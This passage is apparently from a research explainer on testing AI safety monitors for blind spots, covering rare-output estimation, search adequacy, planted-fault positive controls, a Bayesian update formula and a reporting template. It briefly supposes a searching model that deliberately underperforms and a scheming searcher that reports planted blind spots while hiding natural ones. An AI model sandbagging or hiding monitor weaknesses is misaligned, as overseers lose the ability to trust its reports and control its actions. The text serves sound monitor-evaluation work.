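Importance sampling also depends on finding failures to count. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that an estimate can collapse if the altered source rarely produces some of the failures that the original would. For a benchmark in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran small language models on about 4.3 billion random inputs and chose outputs that occurred at rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that the methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none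 for the rarest outputs and gave an estimate of zero. All of those outputs had known rates above zero, so the searches had missed triggering inputs that existed.

Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no examples of the failure. It records a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of those that would produce the rare output. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true. Parulekar and Liu found that it tends to overestimate the rarest rates, which is safer for a monitor than an estimate of zero.

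Estimating the probability of a blind spot can work even when searching for one is hopeless. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A blind spot like this would usually be harmless, since the monitored model couldn't find it either, but it could do harm if someone built it in and knows how to use it.

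None of these experiments estimated a monitor's misses. Like a random test, their methods give a rate only for a specified source of inputs.

### Was the search good enough?

Software testers face the same problem with fuzzers, programs that feed large numbers of inputs to other software to find faults. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a tester can estimate the chance that an attacker will find a flaw the tester missed, but only if the attacker's resources and fuzzer efficiency are similar to or lower than the tester's. Likewise, a search that finds no blind spot in a monitor gives little evidence about whether a monitored model could find one if it is more capable than the searcher, knows more about the monitor or has more tries.

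The searcher's capability matters because stronger attackers succeeded more often in the jailbreak study of 600 pairs of models. This year's best model may therefore find a blind spot that last year's missed. The searcher's knowledge is easier to control, because the tester can give it the monitor's instructions and past verdicts, which is more than the monitored model should have. If the search still fails, the result doesn't depend on keeping that information secret.

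A search that was still producing new ideas when it ended may have stopped too early. *STADS* (2018) applies a method from ecology, the Good-Turing estimate, to software testing. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a searcher makes 1,000 attempts on a monitor and 50 of its strategies appear only once, the next attempt has about a 5% chance of using a new strategy. The estimate is less reliable if the searcher adapts to its results, and it doesn't cover strategies the searcher would never think of.

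A search that finds no blind spot is also weak evidence that none exists if the searching model didn't try. The model might refuse or hold back, as it might when asked to forecast a monitor's misses. Kaur argues that when a model decides to underperform in tests, all its results depend on that one decision, so collecting more of them adds little.

The best check is to test whether the searcher can find a blind spot known to exist. In mutation analysis, software testers do this by planting small faults in a program and counting how many their tests catch. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that the uncaught faults indicate how many real ones remain. Kaur asks for a similar check, called a positive control, in AI testing. A developer could train some copies of a monitor to each ignore a particular kind of harm, then have the searcher test the copies without knowing which are flawed.

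Kaur's formula shows how much a failed search should change a developer's mind. It multiplies the odds that a blind spot exists by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

where q₁ is the chance that the search reports a blind spot when there is one, and q₀ is the chance that it reports one when there is none. If people check every reported miss, q₀ is close to zero. Suppose the searcher found the planted blind spot in 14 of 20 copies, so q₁ is about 70%, and the developer thought a real one was as likely as not. A failed search lowers that probability from 50% to 23%. If the searcher had found only two of the 20, the probability would fall only to 47%.

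If each search has a 70% chance of finding a blind spot, three independent searches would all miss it only about 3% of the time, but independence is hard to achieve. Kaur counts a whole adaptive search as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because each attempt builds on the last. Repeated searches by the same model may also miss the same blind spots, so searches by different models or human experts would add more evidence. Planted blind spots may be easier to find than natural ones, in which case 70% is too high for natural ones. A scheming searcher might also report the planted blind spots and hide the natural ones.

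### What a test report should state

Kaur examined nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. None said how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur's proposed template for clean results has 22 entries. For a test of a monitor, a reader would need at least these:

- The version of the monitor, what it could see, its threshold and its false-alarm rate on ordinary work.
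- Where the harmful inputs came from, how many were independent, and who or what decided that they were harmful.
- The number of misses, the upper limit on the miss rate, and how close the monitor came to missing the inputs it caught.
- Which model or people carried out the search, how they compared in ability with the monitored model, and whether the model had been trained to search.
- What the searcher knew about the monitor, how many attempts it made, and whether it saw the verdicts.
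- How often the same searcher found planted blind spots.

With these details, a developer can make a claim that others can check. Here is an invented example: "The monitor caught all 300 independently written cases of data theft at a 1% false-alarm rate, so we are 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of cases like these. A copy of the monitored model, trained to search for misses, made 5,000 attempts while able to see the monitor's verdicts and found none. In a test on 20 altered monitors, each with a planted blind spot, the same copy found 14 of the blind spots." Readers would still have to decide whether the altered monitors were a fair test, and the developer would need to run a new search once it deployed a stronger model.
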